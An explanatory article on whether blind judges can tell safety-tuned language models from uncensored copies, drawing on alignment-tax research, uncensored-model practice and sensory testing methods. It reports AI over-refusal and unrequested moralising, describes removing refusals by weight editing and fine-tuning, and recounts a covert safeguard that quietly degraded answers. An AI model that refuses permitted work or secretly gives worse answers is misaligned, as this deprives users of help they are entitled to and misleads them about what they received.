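# Can people tell safety-tuned language models from uncensored ones in blind comparison?

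## What is being compared, and why it is hard to compare fairly

A safety-tuned language model is one that its developer has trained to refuse requests the developer considers harmful, or to soften its answers to them. An uncensored model is one trained or altered to rarely or never refuse. Many users say that safety training makes models worse in general, even on harmless requests, and some prefer uncensored models for that reason. Those users usually know which model they are talking to. A blind comparison, in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them, would show whether people still find the safety-tuned model's answers worse.

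Refusals are easy to notice, even in a blind comparison, but hardly anyone has tested directly whether people notice other differences. There seems to be no published experiment in which people tried, without labels, to tell a safety-tuned model from an uncensored copy of the same model. Most of the answer therefore has to come from indirect evidence, and it depends a good deal on which two models are compared.

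### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as web pages often do.

Instruction training teaches a language model to answer prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors supplied examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement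 learning to adjust the first model toward answers that the second scored highly.

Safety training mostly uses the same methods with different examples, pairing requests the developer considers harmful with the refusals or cautious answers it wants. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave the aim its best-known wording in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. An assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless assistant should "politely refuse" to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb. They noted that these criteria conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful, and that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm.

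The safety examples are a small part of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on 550 billion tokens of general text, then on 2.15 million conversations totaling about 4 billion tokens. About 150,000 of those conversations, or 7%, were safety examples. They then trained it on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, of which 26,000 dealt with safety. The other examples taught science, chat and following instructions in the same runs as the safety examples. A pipeline like that has no separate safety stage, so nobody can stop training just before one.

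Some refusals are also harder to recognise than others. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, graded answers to unsafe requests on a scale from full refusal to full compliance. A full refusal is a flat statement that the model will not answer, and an explained refusal adds the reason. In a diversion refusal, the model answers a safer question than the one the user asked. For example, when asked for false claims about voting procedures, it gives the correct procedures. Next on the scale is partial compliance, which is a few vague sentences with no real guidance. A blind judge would spot a flat refusal at once, but could easily mistake a diversion or a vague reply for the work of a weak model. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and users complain about this kind of refusal most readily.

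### Kinds of uncensored model

People use the word "uncensored" for models that have little in common. Some hobbyists take a freely downloadable model and fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations from which they have removed the refusals. These conversations also teach the model a style, so it differs from the developer's own assistant in more than its willingness to answer. Other people edit the weights (the numbers set by training) of a finished safety-tuned model so that it stops refusing. This refusal-removed copy, often called "abliterated", is otherwise the same model. Developers sometimes train a helpful-only version, which learns to follow instructions without learning to refuse. They use it for internal testing and seldom release it to the public. Some users just mean another company's product with looser rules.

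Comparing two companies' products is the easiest test to run and the least informative. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT work, gave an example from image generation in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with tighter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and the two rivals were more widely adopted. Leike added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

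Comparing a safety-tuned model with an uncensored copy of the same model, run with identical settings, isolates the effect of safety training. People who form their opinions at home rarely have such a matched pair. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for names and tags such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", and by September 2025 had collected 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million tracked downloads. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters (the count of a model's weights), which fits on a good home graphics card. More than half of the repositories held files packaged for consumer hardware, and nearly half showed signs of compression, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. A person who runs one of these models next to a big commercial chatbot is comparing a small and possibly compressed model with a far larger one, and may attribute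 the whole difference to censorship.

Downloads don't show how many people use these models, and the total is only slightly above the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the 8,608 models probably include some that nobody altered to stop refusals. Models labelled "uncensored" still refuse some unsafe requests, and ordinary models comply with some. In the journal version of the study, Sokhansanj reported that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. An earlier preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, so the gap deserves more weight than the exact figures.

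Even a matched pair is an imperfect comparison when its uncensored half is a refusal-removed copy. The copy has been through all of the original's training, and the edit targets only refusals, so that training's other effects on tone, caution and phrasing probably remain. Tice and colleagues offer some indirect support. They added documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's pretraining text, about 1% of the total, then gave that model and an ordinary one identical later training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model picked the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios and the ordinary one in 34%. The study did not test refusal removal, but if a disposition from pretraining lasts through millions of later examples, an edit aimed at refusals seems unlikely to remove it.

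On an opposing view, safety training changes a model's output but leaves its inner workings mostly the same. The edit would then miss little of what the training changed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat such accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, which seems right for now.

A blind test of a refusal-removed copy against its original mainly measures what is lost by refusing. If safety training had also made the model's prose blander, both versions would be bland, and judges who found no difference between them would have missed a real loss. A helpful-only version of the model would be a better comparison, but few people outside the companies that train such models could run that test.

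### The alignment tax, and where it could show

Any loss of ability or usefulness that comes from training a model to be safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some writers use it more broadly. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page also includes developers' time and extra computing, and Leike separated a performance tax from the cost of development and the delay before release. Only the performance tax affects the answers people read. Leike suggested measuring it by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

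Askell and colleagues were among the first to look for the tax in language models, and they found little of it. To make their models helpful, honest and harmless, they used a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite assistant. With this prompt, the smaller models did worse on two coding tests, while the two largest did better. Models of every size did slightly worse at predicting words. But the assistant never refused a harmful request in the sample conversations, so the prompt was very different from training a model to refuse, and they cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

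Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their models scored below GPT-3, the raw model they had started from, on some public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation. Mixing pretraining text back in during the last step removed most of the loss. Their contractors preferred the trained model's answers to those of raw GPT-3 85% of the time. Tice and colleagues later reported a small loss too, with their added documents lowering scores by no more than 4 percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks.

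None of this settles the users' complaint, because the two early papers use the wrong baseline for it. People who download an uncensored model want an assistant that follows instructions and does not refuse, not a raw model that only continues the prompt. The 85% preference figure shows the value of instruction training, and Leike pointed out that figures like it leave out the drawbacks of content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

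A safety-tuned model and its uncensored copy could differ in three ways. One could refuse more often than the other, and refusals tend to lose votes when people compare answers blind. Their answers could differ in tone and content, with one model adding warnings or moral advice, hedging its conclusions, or leaving out details. They could also differ in ability, which would show up as factual errors and broken code. Researchers can measure ability on matched pairs without asking for anyone's opinion.

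Human judges may miss a real difference in ability between models. When Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models in blind conversations, ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed at 52 billion. They thought the two largest models still differed in ability, and attributed the similar ratings to the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. To avoid revealing which model was which, they randomized the order of the two answers and displayed both at the speed of the slower model, since raters could otherwise recognize a small model by its faster output.

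### Filters and routing

An app's responses depend on more than its trained model. The company may screen the user's request or the model's answer, add instructions the user never sees, or send the request to a different model. A user who finds a chatbot prudish could be reacting to any of these, and removing refusals from the model's weights would change none of them.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared answers from the public website and the API, the interface through which programmers send requests, for what is nominally the same model. In October 2025 they submitted 100 sensitive statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and crime, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 by both routes, then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated. The table shows how many pairs out of 100 had the more moderated answer from each route. In the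 remaining pairs, the judge saw no difference in moderation.

| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges found a difference in the same direction, but its size depended almost entirely on who was judging. The two humans, both co-authors with experience in the field, saw a difference in moderation in 10 of the 100 Gemini pairs and 4 of the ChatGPT pairs. This is weak evidence that people would notice the filtering at all. The difference in length was much more obvious. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. Lipphardt and colleagues included no harmless statements for comparison, and they could not tell from outside whether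 policy or some technical setting caused the differences. In a blind test, two answers "from GPT-5" may therefore not be comparable unless both came through the same interface.

Routing can also change which model replies. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

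Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their filters, so a blind test between them would measure the classifiers, not safety training. In most sessions the filters would not be triggered, and judges would have no difference to detect. When they were triggered, judges would be comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, and many of those requests would be innocent. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets the classifiers to catch requests it knows are probably benign, and that users experience this as the model refusing. A new classifier, announced on 30 June, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, so votes on "Fable 5" from early June and from July apply to somewhat different products.

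Anthropic had also built in a safeguard that would give users a worse answer without refusing the request or notifying them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reported the day after the launch that the system card, the technical document published with the model, described measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

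## Three positions on what safety training costs the user

People who argue about whether safety training makes models worse for users mostly take one of three positions. Makers and users of uncensored models say that it does and that users notice the difference. Developers of safety-tuned models tend to say that the effect is small apart from refusals, and that much of what users report comes from their expectations. Other critics doubt that a blind vote could settle the question, because voters reward the wrong things.

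### The cost is real and users feel it

In the 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford gave four reasons for making such models. One is that a model should obey the owner of the computer it runs on, just as a toaster does what its owner wants: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford also objected that popular models follow American culture and lean toward progressive politics, and argued that every group deserves its own model. The third reason is that safety-tuned models refuse legitimate requests, such as those for fiction about torture and murder, erotic roleplay, or information about bombs for someone who is merely curious. Finally, Hartford argued that anyone who wants to build different values into a model needs to start with one that has none built in.

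Hartford's ownership argument does not depend on the quality of ordinary answers, so it would hold even if nobody could tell the models apart in a blind test. Hartford called OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and thought public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. Hartford later published a rebuttal that GPT-4 had written on request, and its first objection was the risk of misuse rather than the quality of answers. *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, the download page for a later model in Hartford's Dolphin series, has the same argument. It says that Dolphin "does not impose its ethics or guidelines on you".

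The makers of WizardLM, an early open chatbot, had trained Meta's LLaMA model on answers from ChatGPT, including refusals, which WizardLM learned to imitate. Hartford deleted the refusals, along with answers that seemed biased, and trained LLaMA on the rest, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The two versions therefore differ in little except those examples, though any blandness in ChatGPT's other answers went into both.

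Later makers complained about how mainstream models answer, as well as about their refusals. Nous Research wrote in *Freedom at the Frontier*, its announcement of the Hermes 3 models, that many models refuse simple questions or "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) called the fault "policy rigidity". They gave several models prompts that included role-play, distressed users and political analysis. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers about being an AI, or reshaped the answer to fit safety rules, even when the prompt was plainly fictional. Hermes 4 stayed in character more often.

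Teknium and colleagues built Hermes 4 themselves and describe no blinding for these comparisons. Their benchmark scores are also little evidence that refusing less makes a model write better. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 79.3 on a creative writing benchmark, while DeepSeek R1, a larger model that refused far more of their test requests, scored 80.3.

Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked for moralising in 24 writing sessions with one of Google's Gemini models. In each session they said they wanted the hero to realise that lying was the only way to save the day, then checked whether the model added an unrequested moral lesson. By majority vote of the three authors, it did so in 5 of the 12 sessions on harmless topics, such as making breakfast, and in 1 of the 12 on dark ones, such as a serial killer. If that pattern held up, the moralising would reach people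 who never ask for anything risky. Li and colleagues suggested that such habits are often by-products of safety training, but they had no uncensored version to compare, and they agreed only moderately on what counted as moralising.

Novelists complain mainly that safety-tuned models write bland fiction. Sudowrite, which sells AI writing software, warns dark fantasy writers that a general AI tool will give them "a softened version", with a sanitised villain and no torture scene. Yet it recommends combining its own model, Muse, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a safety-tuned model from a big developer.

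Sudowrite's co-founder James Yu had a different explanation. He told Copple, in *Fiction writers are piling into AI*, that the big companies' models "are getting worse for creative writing" because the companies tune them for coding, emails and reports. The essayist Gwern likewise argued, in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, that tuning from human feedback in general makes chat models "boring & uncreative". Part of the mechanism is mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few patterns. If Yu and Gwern are right, the blandness is real but safety training is at most one cause of it, and removing a model's refusals would not restore its range.

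A broader argument is that training a model to avoid some outputs disrupts others. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist James Zou compared fine-tuning to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. The article suggested that OpenAI may have weakened some of GPT-4's other abilities by making it less likely to offend. This was speculation about an older model, but the mechanism is plausible.

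Some makers claim the reverse effect for their edited copies. On the download page for *GLM-4.6-Derestricted-v3*, ArliAI suggests that the altered model may reason better than the original because it is "no longer wasting compute resources on suppressing its own outputs". This is doubtful if taken literally, since a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not it is about to refuse. The claim makes more sense for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they can use some of that reasoning to decide whether a request is allowed. Unlike the complaint about blandness, this claim implies that a refusal-removed copy should do better than its original on harmless tasks.

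### Apart from refusals, the cost is small

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave the classic statement of the opposite view in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their answer to whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities was "an almost-categorical no". They trained models of seven sizes to be both helpful and harmless, then tested them on tasks such as trivia, common sense and completing stories. The smaller models did much worse after the training, a loss the researchers called severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples, and about as well as before with them. Trivia was the only test on which the large models did not improve. In a separate experiment, the same kind of training made models that had already learned to code better at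 programming.

Those tests, like the other early studies, used a raw model as the baseline. But Bai and colleagues also trained helpful-only models and had crowdworkers choose between answers from different models. They concluded that the models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were "both very helpful and much less harmful", which is a weaker claim than saying they were as helpful as the helpful-only ones. The result for small models also matters, because the most common uncensored models have about 8 billion parameters, fewer than either of the sizes that gained. But a model of that size today is far more capable than one from 2022, so the size at which models start to gain has probably changed.

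Bai and colleagues treated over-caution as a training mistake that developers could correct. Their earlier models gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which "greatly limited" the models' usefulness. The researchers traced this to their harmlessness data, for which crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers. That data taught the model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a difficult request looks like, so the model could easily score well by saying "I can't answer that." The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness.

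OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in October 2025. According to Gizmodo, he said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users" who had no such problems. Some users had been calling it "lobotomized". The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT respond more like a real person* quoted him as saying new tools would let OpenAI "safely relax" most of the restrictions. When critics attacked the plan, which included erotica for adults, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported, and promised to avoid being paternalistic.

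Altman conceded much of the first position here and used some of its vocabulary, but he treated the drawbacks for users as something a developer can reduce. His concession does not show whether the model had become less capable or only more cautious in its answers.

More recent statements also attribute what users lose to refusals and filters. For example, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 whenever Fable 5's filters were not triggered, though this claim concerns filters and not training. Tice and colleagues reported a "minimal safety tax" for their pretraining method, but that method does not teach a model to refuse. Developers also have an interest in saying that users lose little to safety measures, and none of these statements is based on a blind comparison with an uncensored copy.

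This position also holds that users remember refusals, and that someone who has met several may blame the next weak answer on censorship too. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* that what people were told about a model changed their ratings of it but not the quality of the work they did with it. In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a discussion thread about one of Hartford's models, a user who knew the model was uncensored called it "refreshingly honest and direct". Another user asked what "uncensored" meant, because the model was still refusing requests.

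Some users object to a model's refusals but not to its writing. In *Gemini 2.5 Creative writing vs. filtering*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user ranked the model's fiction far above its rivals' and saw no moral slant in its characters. But the user got refusals or blank replies on themes that are normal in adult novels, such as those in *1984* and *The Handmaid's Tale*.

### Blind votes cannot settle it

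Proponents of the third position argue that people choosing between two answers favour length, warmth and agreement, and miss errors they don't know enough to notice. Critics of public arena rankings often say the same. The position's proponents take no view on how much users lose through safety training.

In 2025, updates to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", in Sam Altman's words. Fortune quoted a commenter who thought that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side", but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. If so, a vote on one answer would favour a model that people would soon tire of. The same could be true of an uncensored model's bluntness or a safety-tuned model's careful warnings.

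Evidence also suggests that people are poor at spotting errors. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of labels that indicate how reliable a chatbot's answer is, participants rated the accuracy of answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before learning which were correct. Correct answers received an average rating of 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If removing refusals made a model slightly less accurate, voters with similar difficulty spotting errors would hardly mark it down.

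People may also fail to notice a chatbot's influence on them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked with both a chatbot tuned to shift their moral judgements and a control version, and rated the two about equally likeable and convincing. These ratings don't establish the study's conclusion that participants were unaware of the influence. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference in liking, and participants who liked the two chatbots equally might still have been able to tell them apart if asked.

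That gap also limits the third position, whose arguments are about preference votes. Flattery doesn't help a model in a test where judges only have to identify which model wrote each response, because their answers are either right or wrong. The critics' case against votes is strong, but it gives no reason to avoid that kind of blind test.

### What each position predicts

The table covers a comparison in which judges see a matched pair without labels. Few holders of these positions have made explicit forecasts, so the table gives what their arguments imply. Ordinary prompts are requests that nobody would consider harmful. Sensitive prompts are requests that the safety-tuned model might refuse or answer with hedging, including harmless ones that look dangerous.

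| Position | Ordinary prompts | Sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is real and users feel it | Judges can tell the two apart and prefer the uncensored copy | Judges clearly prefer the uncensored copy, even when both models answer |
| Apart from refusals, the cost is small | Judges do little better than chance and split their votes evenly | The uncensored copy wins when the other refuses; votes are about even when both answer |
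| Blind votes cannot settle it | The longer, warmer or more agreeable answer wins, whichever model wrote it | The uncensored copy usually wins, even when its answer is wrong |

All three positions predict that the uncensored copy will win on sensitive prompts overall, so that result would not distinguish among them. A test that combined sensitive and ordinary prompts into a single score would be nearly useless. The informative cases are ordinary prompts and sensitive prompts that both models answer.

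Even there, a tie on ordinary prompts would fit the second position, or the third if voters had missed a real loss of accuracy. A win for the uncensored copy could come from better answers or just longer ones. Hartford could accept a tie, having never claimed that ordinary answers suffer. Gwern and Yu could too if the uncensored copy was made by removing refusals from the tuned model, since both models would then have been through the tuning they complain about. A tie would count against ArliAI's suggestion that removing refusals improves the rest of the model.

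### The cruxes

Five questions separate the positions:

1. What counts as telling two models apart? A judge might notice a difference without preferring either answer, or notice it only after a long conversation. The first position needs a difference that ordinary users can perceive, and the second can allow one that only a trained reader would find.

2. How strong are labels? If the word "uncensored" can produce most of the reported improvement by itself, users' testimony is weak evidence for the first position. Some label effects are small. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people talking to a flattering chatbot, the most severe of three warnings lowered the rated quality of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations, just under the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to care about. A label that people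 have gone looking for may sway them more than a warning they did not ask for.

3. How much of the preference do refusals explain? The second position depends on the answer being nearly all of it. Evidence from prompts that both models answer would count for more here than any number of votes against refusals.

4. What remains when neither model refuses? Moralising, hedging and softened villains could all survive in answers that comply. If they do, it matters whether safety training put them there or the general tuning that Yu and Gwern blame, because only the first would be a cost of safety.

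5. Do votes track quality? If voters can recognise the better answer, an even split on ordinary prompts is good evidence that little has been lost. If they mostly reward manner, someone has to check the answers for errors separately, and the vote shows only which model people enjoy reading.

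## How to test whether people can tell two things apart

Food companies and audio engineers developed most of the methods for testing whether people notice a change in a recipe or an amplifier. The same methods work for language models with a few adjustments.

### Noticing, preferring and being better

Whether people notice a difference between two answers, which one they prefer and which one is better are separate questions that need separate evidence. A discrimination test measures whether people notice a difference, and the experimenter, who knows where each sample came from, can mark their responses right or wrong. A preference test measures which answer people like more, so it has no correct response. Someone may well prefer a confident reply that gets a drug dose wrong to a hedged one that gets it right, so finding out which answer is better requires checking both against a standard,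 for example by running the code or looking up the dose.

Product researchers also treat preference, perceived difference and acceptability as separate questions. The standards body ASTM states that its paired preference test "does not address whether or not two samples are perceived as different". ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, advice from a network of sensory research institutes, notes that someone may prefer one product to another and find both unacceptable. Buchanan and Henderson's *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* (1992) compares three questions about pairs of products: which one people preferred, which one was Brand X, and whether the two were the same. Each question has biases that can make people seem better or worse at telling products apart than they are.

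A tied preference vote between a safety-tuned model and its uncensored copy could mean that nobody noticed a difference, or that everybody did but disagreed about which model they preferred. Suppose 100 people compare a blunt model with a cautious one, and all of them can tell which is which every time. If 50 prefer the blunt model and 50 prefer the cautious one, the vote is 50–50, the same as the average result if all 100 had chosen by tossing a coin.

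Asking everyone to choose a second time helps show whether tastes are divided or people are guessing. People with real preferences make the same choice again, while about half of those who are guessing switch. The market researcher Mark Moody worked through an example in which 250 people compared two oatmeal recipes and 55% preferred recipe A, too small a lead to be statistically significant. In the second round, 40 people switched from A to B and 40 from B to A. Guessers should repeat their first choice about as often as they change it, so if 80 people switched, about 80 others repeated their choice by luck. By this estimate, 160 of the 250 could not tell the recipes apart. Of the remaining 90, 57 preferred A and 33 preferred B.

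Moody warned that the estimate can be too high, because someone with no real preference may pick the other product the second time to balance their first choice. In product tests, often 60 to 80% of people could not tell the products apart. A repeated test of language models would need new prompts or newly generated answers, since voters might remember which text they chose before.

### Four tests with right answers

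In an ABX test, the subject gets two known samples, A and B, and an unknown one, X, which is randomly either A or B. The subject has to say which. W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs described a version of the test in 1950, in which listeners heard the three sounds once, in order. Later equipment let people switch among them freely. According to *By the Numbers* (Burstein, 1990), audio testers typically ran 16 trials and let subjects listen to A, B and X as often as they liked.

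Someone who is only guessing has a 50% chance of being right on each trial. In 16 trials there are 65,536 possible sequences of right and wrong answers, all equally likely for a guesser, and 2,517 of them contain 12 or more right answers. The probability of getting 12 or more right by guessing is therefore 2,517/65,536, or 0.038, which is below the customary limit of 0.05. This probability is one-sided, since it counts only unusually good scores. A guesser gets 11 or more right with probability 0.105, so a score of 11 would not meet the limit.

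A good score is less impressive when many people have tried. If 20 people guess, the chance that at least one gets 12 or more right is about 54%. If dozens of users on an internet forum test themselves and the successful ones post their scores, some results will look convincing even if the models are indistinguishable.

The other common designs differ in what the subject receives and what the experimenter asks.

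| Test | What the subject gets | Question | Right by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX | Two known samples and one unknown | Is X the same as A or B? | 1/2 |
| Duo-trio | One known sample and two unknown | Which unknown matches the known one? | 1/2 |
| Triangle | Three unknown samples, two of them alike | Which is the odd one out? | 1/3 |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Two unknown samples | Which has more of a named quality? | 1/2 |

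In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the experimenter has to name the quality being compared, such as sweetness, in advance. For language models, the experimenter might ask which answer is more preachy, or which came from the model that never refuses. The other three tests don't require naming a quality, so they suit a difference that nobody has yet described.

All four tests need some adapting for text. Two sips from the same bottle are practically identical, but a language model usually words its answer differently each time. If the experimenter showed the same text as both A and X, anyone could match the two without noticing anything about the models. So X has to be a new answer, perhaps to a different prompt, and the subject has to recognise what one model's answers have in common. This is harder than matching sips, and subjects will probably need several examples from each model.

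### Measuring the size of a difference

Guessers get some answers right, so the share of right answers overstates how many people can tell. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the usual correction:

share of discriminators = (share correct − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

Suppose 100 people each do one triangle test and 45 get it right. The chance rate is 1/3, so the estimated share of people who could tell the samples apart is (0.45 − 1/3)/(2/3), or 17.5%. By this estimate, about 17 or 18 people could tell, and about a third of the others guessed right. With only 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 32%.

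The correction treats each person as either always detecting the difference or always guessing, which Christensen considers almost always unreasonable. Most people notice a small difference on some trials and miss it on others. The estimated share of people who can tell the difference also depends on which test they took, even when the samples are the same.

Sensory scientists therefore prefer a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time. One sip of a drink may taste sweeter than the next from the same glass, and one answer from a cautious model may read as more cautious than another. The value of d′ is the distance between the average impressions that two things make, divided by the standard deviation of this variation, or noise. A d′ of 0 means that nobody can do better than chance, and a d′ of 1 means that the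 two averages are one standard deviation apart.

In a forced-choice test, the subject picks the sample with the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′. Both impressions are noisy, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1. The subject is right whenever the noise does not reverse the order, which gives

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

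where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For d′ = 0.5, this is Φ(0.354), or about 64%. The table applies this formula and Christensen's formulas for the other two tests to differences of three sizes.

| d′ | Forced choice | Duo-trio | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 75% | 60% |

The figures for a d′ of 1 match a worked example in Bi and Kuesten's *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*. Correcting them for guessing gives a share of discriminators of 52% for the forced-choice test, 16% for the duo-trio test and 13% for the triangle test, even though the people and samples could be the same in all three. A headline such as "only 13% of people could tell" therefore means little without the name of the test.

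Forced choice does better because the subject knows what to look for and only has to pick the sample with more of it. In a triangle test, the subject has to compare distances. The odd sample stands out only if it seems further from the other two than they seem from each other. When the real difference is small, noise often makes the two matching samples seem further apart than they are, and the subject picks one of them instead. The duo-trio test has the same weakness. Its formula is equivalent to

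proportion correct = 1/2 + 2 × [Φ(d′/√2) − 1/2] × [Φ(d′/√6) − 1/2]

When d′ is small, both brackets are small, so their product adds almost nothing to 1/2. An ABX subject who just judges which reference X resembles more also scores barely above 1/2.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the type of test. Christensen calculated that a triangle test needs 297 trials for an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.9. The approximate formula in the same document gives about 26 trials for a forced-choice test and about 330 for a duo-trio test. Forced choice loses this advantage if the experimenter asks about the wrong quality. For example, asking which answer is more preachy would be a poor test of two models that are equally preachy but differ in how much detail they give.

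### Preferences between identical samples

In food tests, a placebo pair is two identical samples that the experimenter presents as if they might differ. Most people state a preference anyway. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such pairs to more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were potato crisps and the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. Moving the option elsewhere on the sheet made no significant difference. Offering two or three kinds of "no preference" raised the share who chose one of them to as much as 60%.

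*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) also found that a majority of consumers reported false preferences, in tests with crisps, orange juice and biscuits. Having people rate how much they liked each sample produced slightly fewer false preferences. *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of 90 consumers by the sensory-testing company Compusense, in which fewer than 30% chose "no preference" under any of three test designs. Even people whose preferences were consistent within one design often contradicted themselves in another. The group as a whole still favoured the sweeter drink and the saltier crisps, so combined votes can show a group's real preference even when individual votes are unreliable.

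The test encourages these false preferences, because asking which of two samples is better implies that one of them is. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) changed the instructions and questions to remove that pressure. Usually, only 20 to 35% of consumers state no preference between identical samples. With the new wording, 80 to 90% did. So most people who report a false preference will correctly report no preference once the test makes that answer acceptable.

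Placebo results give a baseline for judging a real comparison. Suppose 100 people given a placebo pair split 35–30–35, with the middle 30 stating no preference. If a real pair also produces 35–30–35, there is no evidence that the group favours either product, even though 70 people named one. A split of 50–30–20 would be evidence of a preference, because a placebo pair would produce a result at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand tests. The baseline has to come from the same kind of product because the rate of false preferences varies between products. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, addresses this problem with statistical tests for comparing real results with placebo data.

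The equivalent for language models would be two answers that one model generated separately for the same prompt. The answers would not be identical, and a voter could have a good reason to prefer one, but neither side should win consistently over many prompts. If both answers came from one model, and voters who believe they are comparing a censored model with an uncensored one still explain at length which was which, explanations like these are weak evidence about real pairs.

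### Failing to find a difference

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. Someone who identifies X correctly 70% of the time can tell the two things apart, but has only a 45% chance of getting the 12 or more correct answers needed to pass a 16-trial ABX test. A careless experimenter would report a failed test as proof that the two things are indistinguishable.

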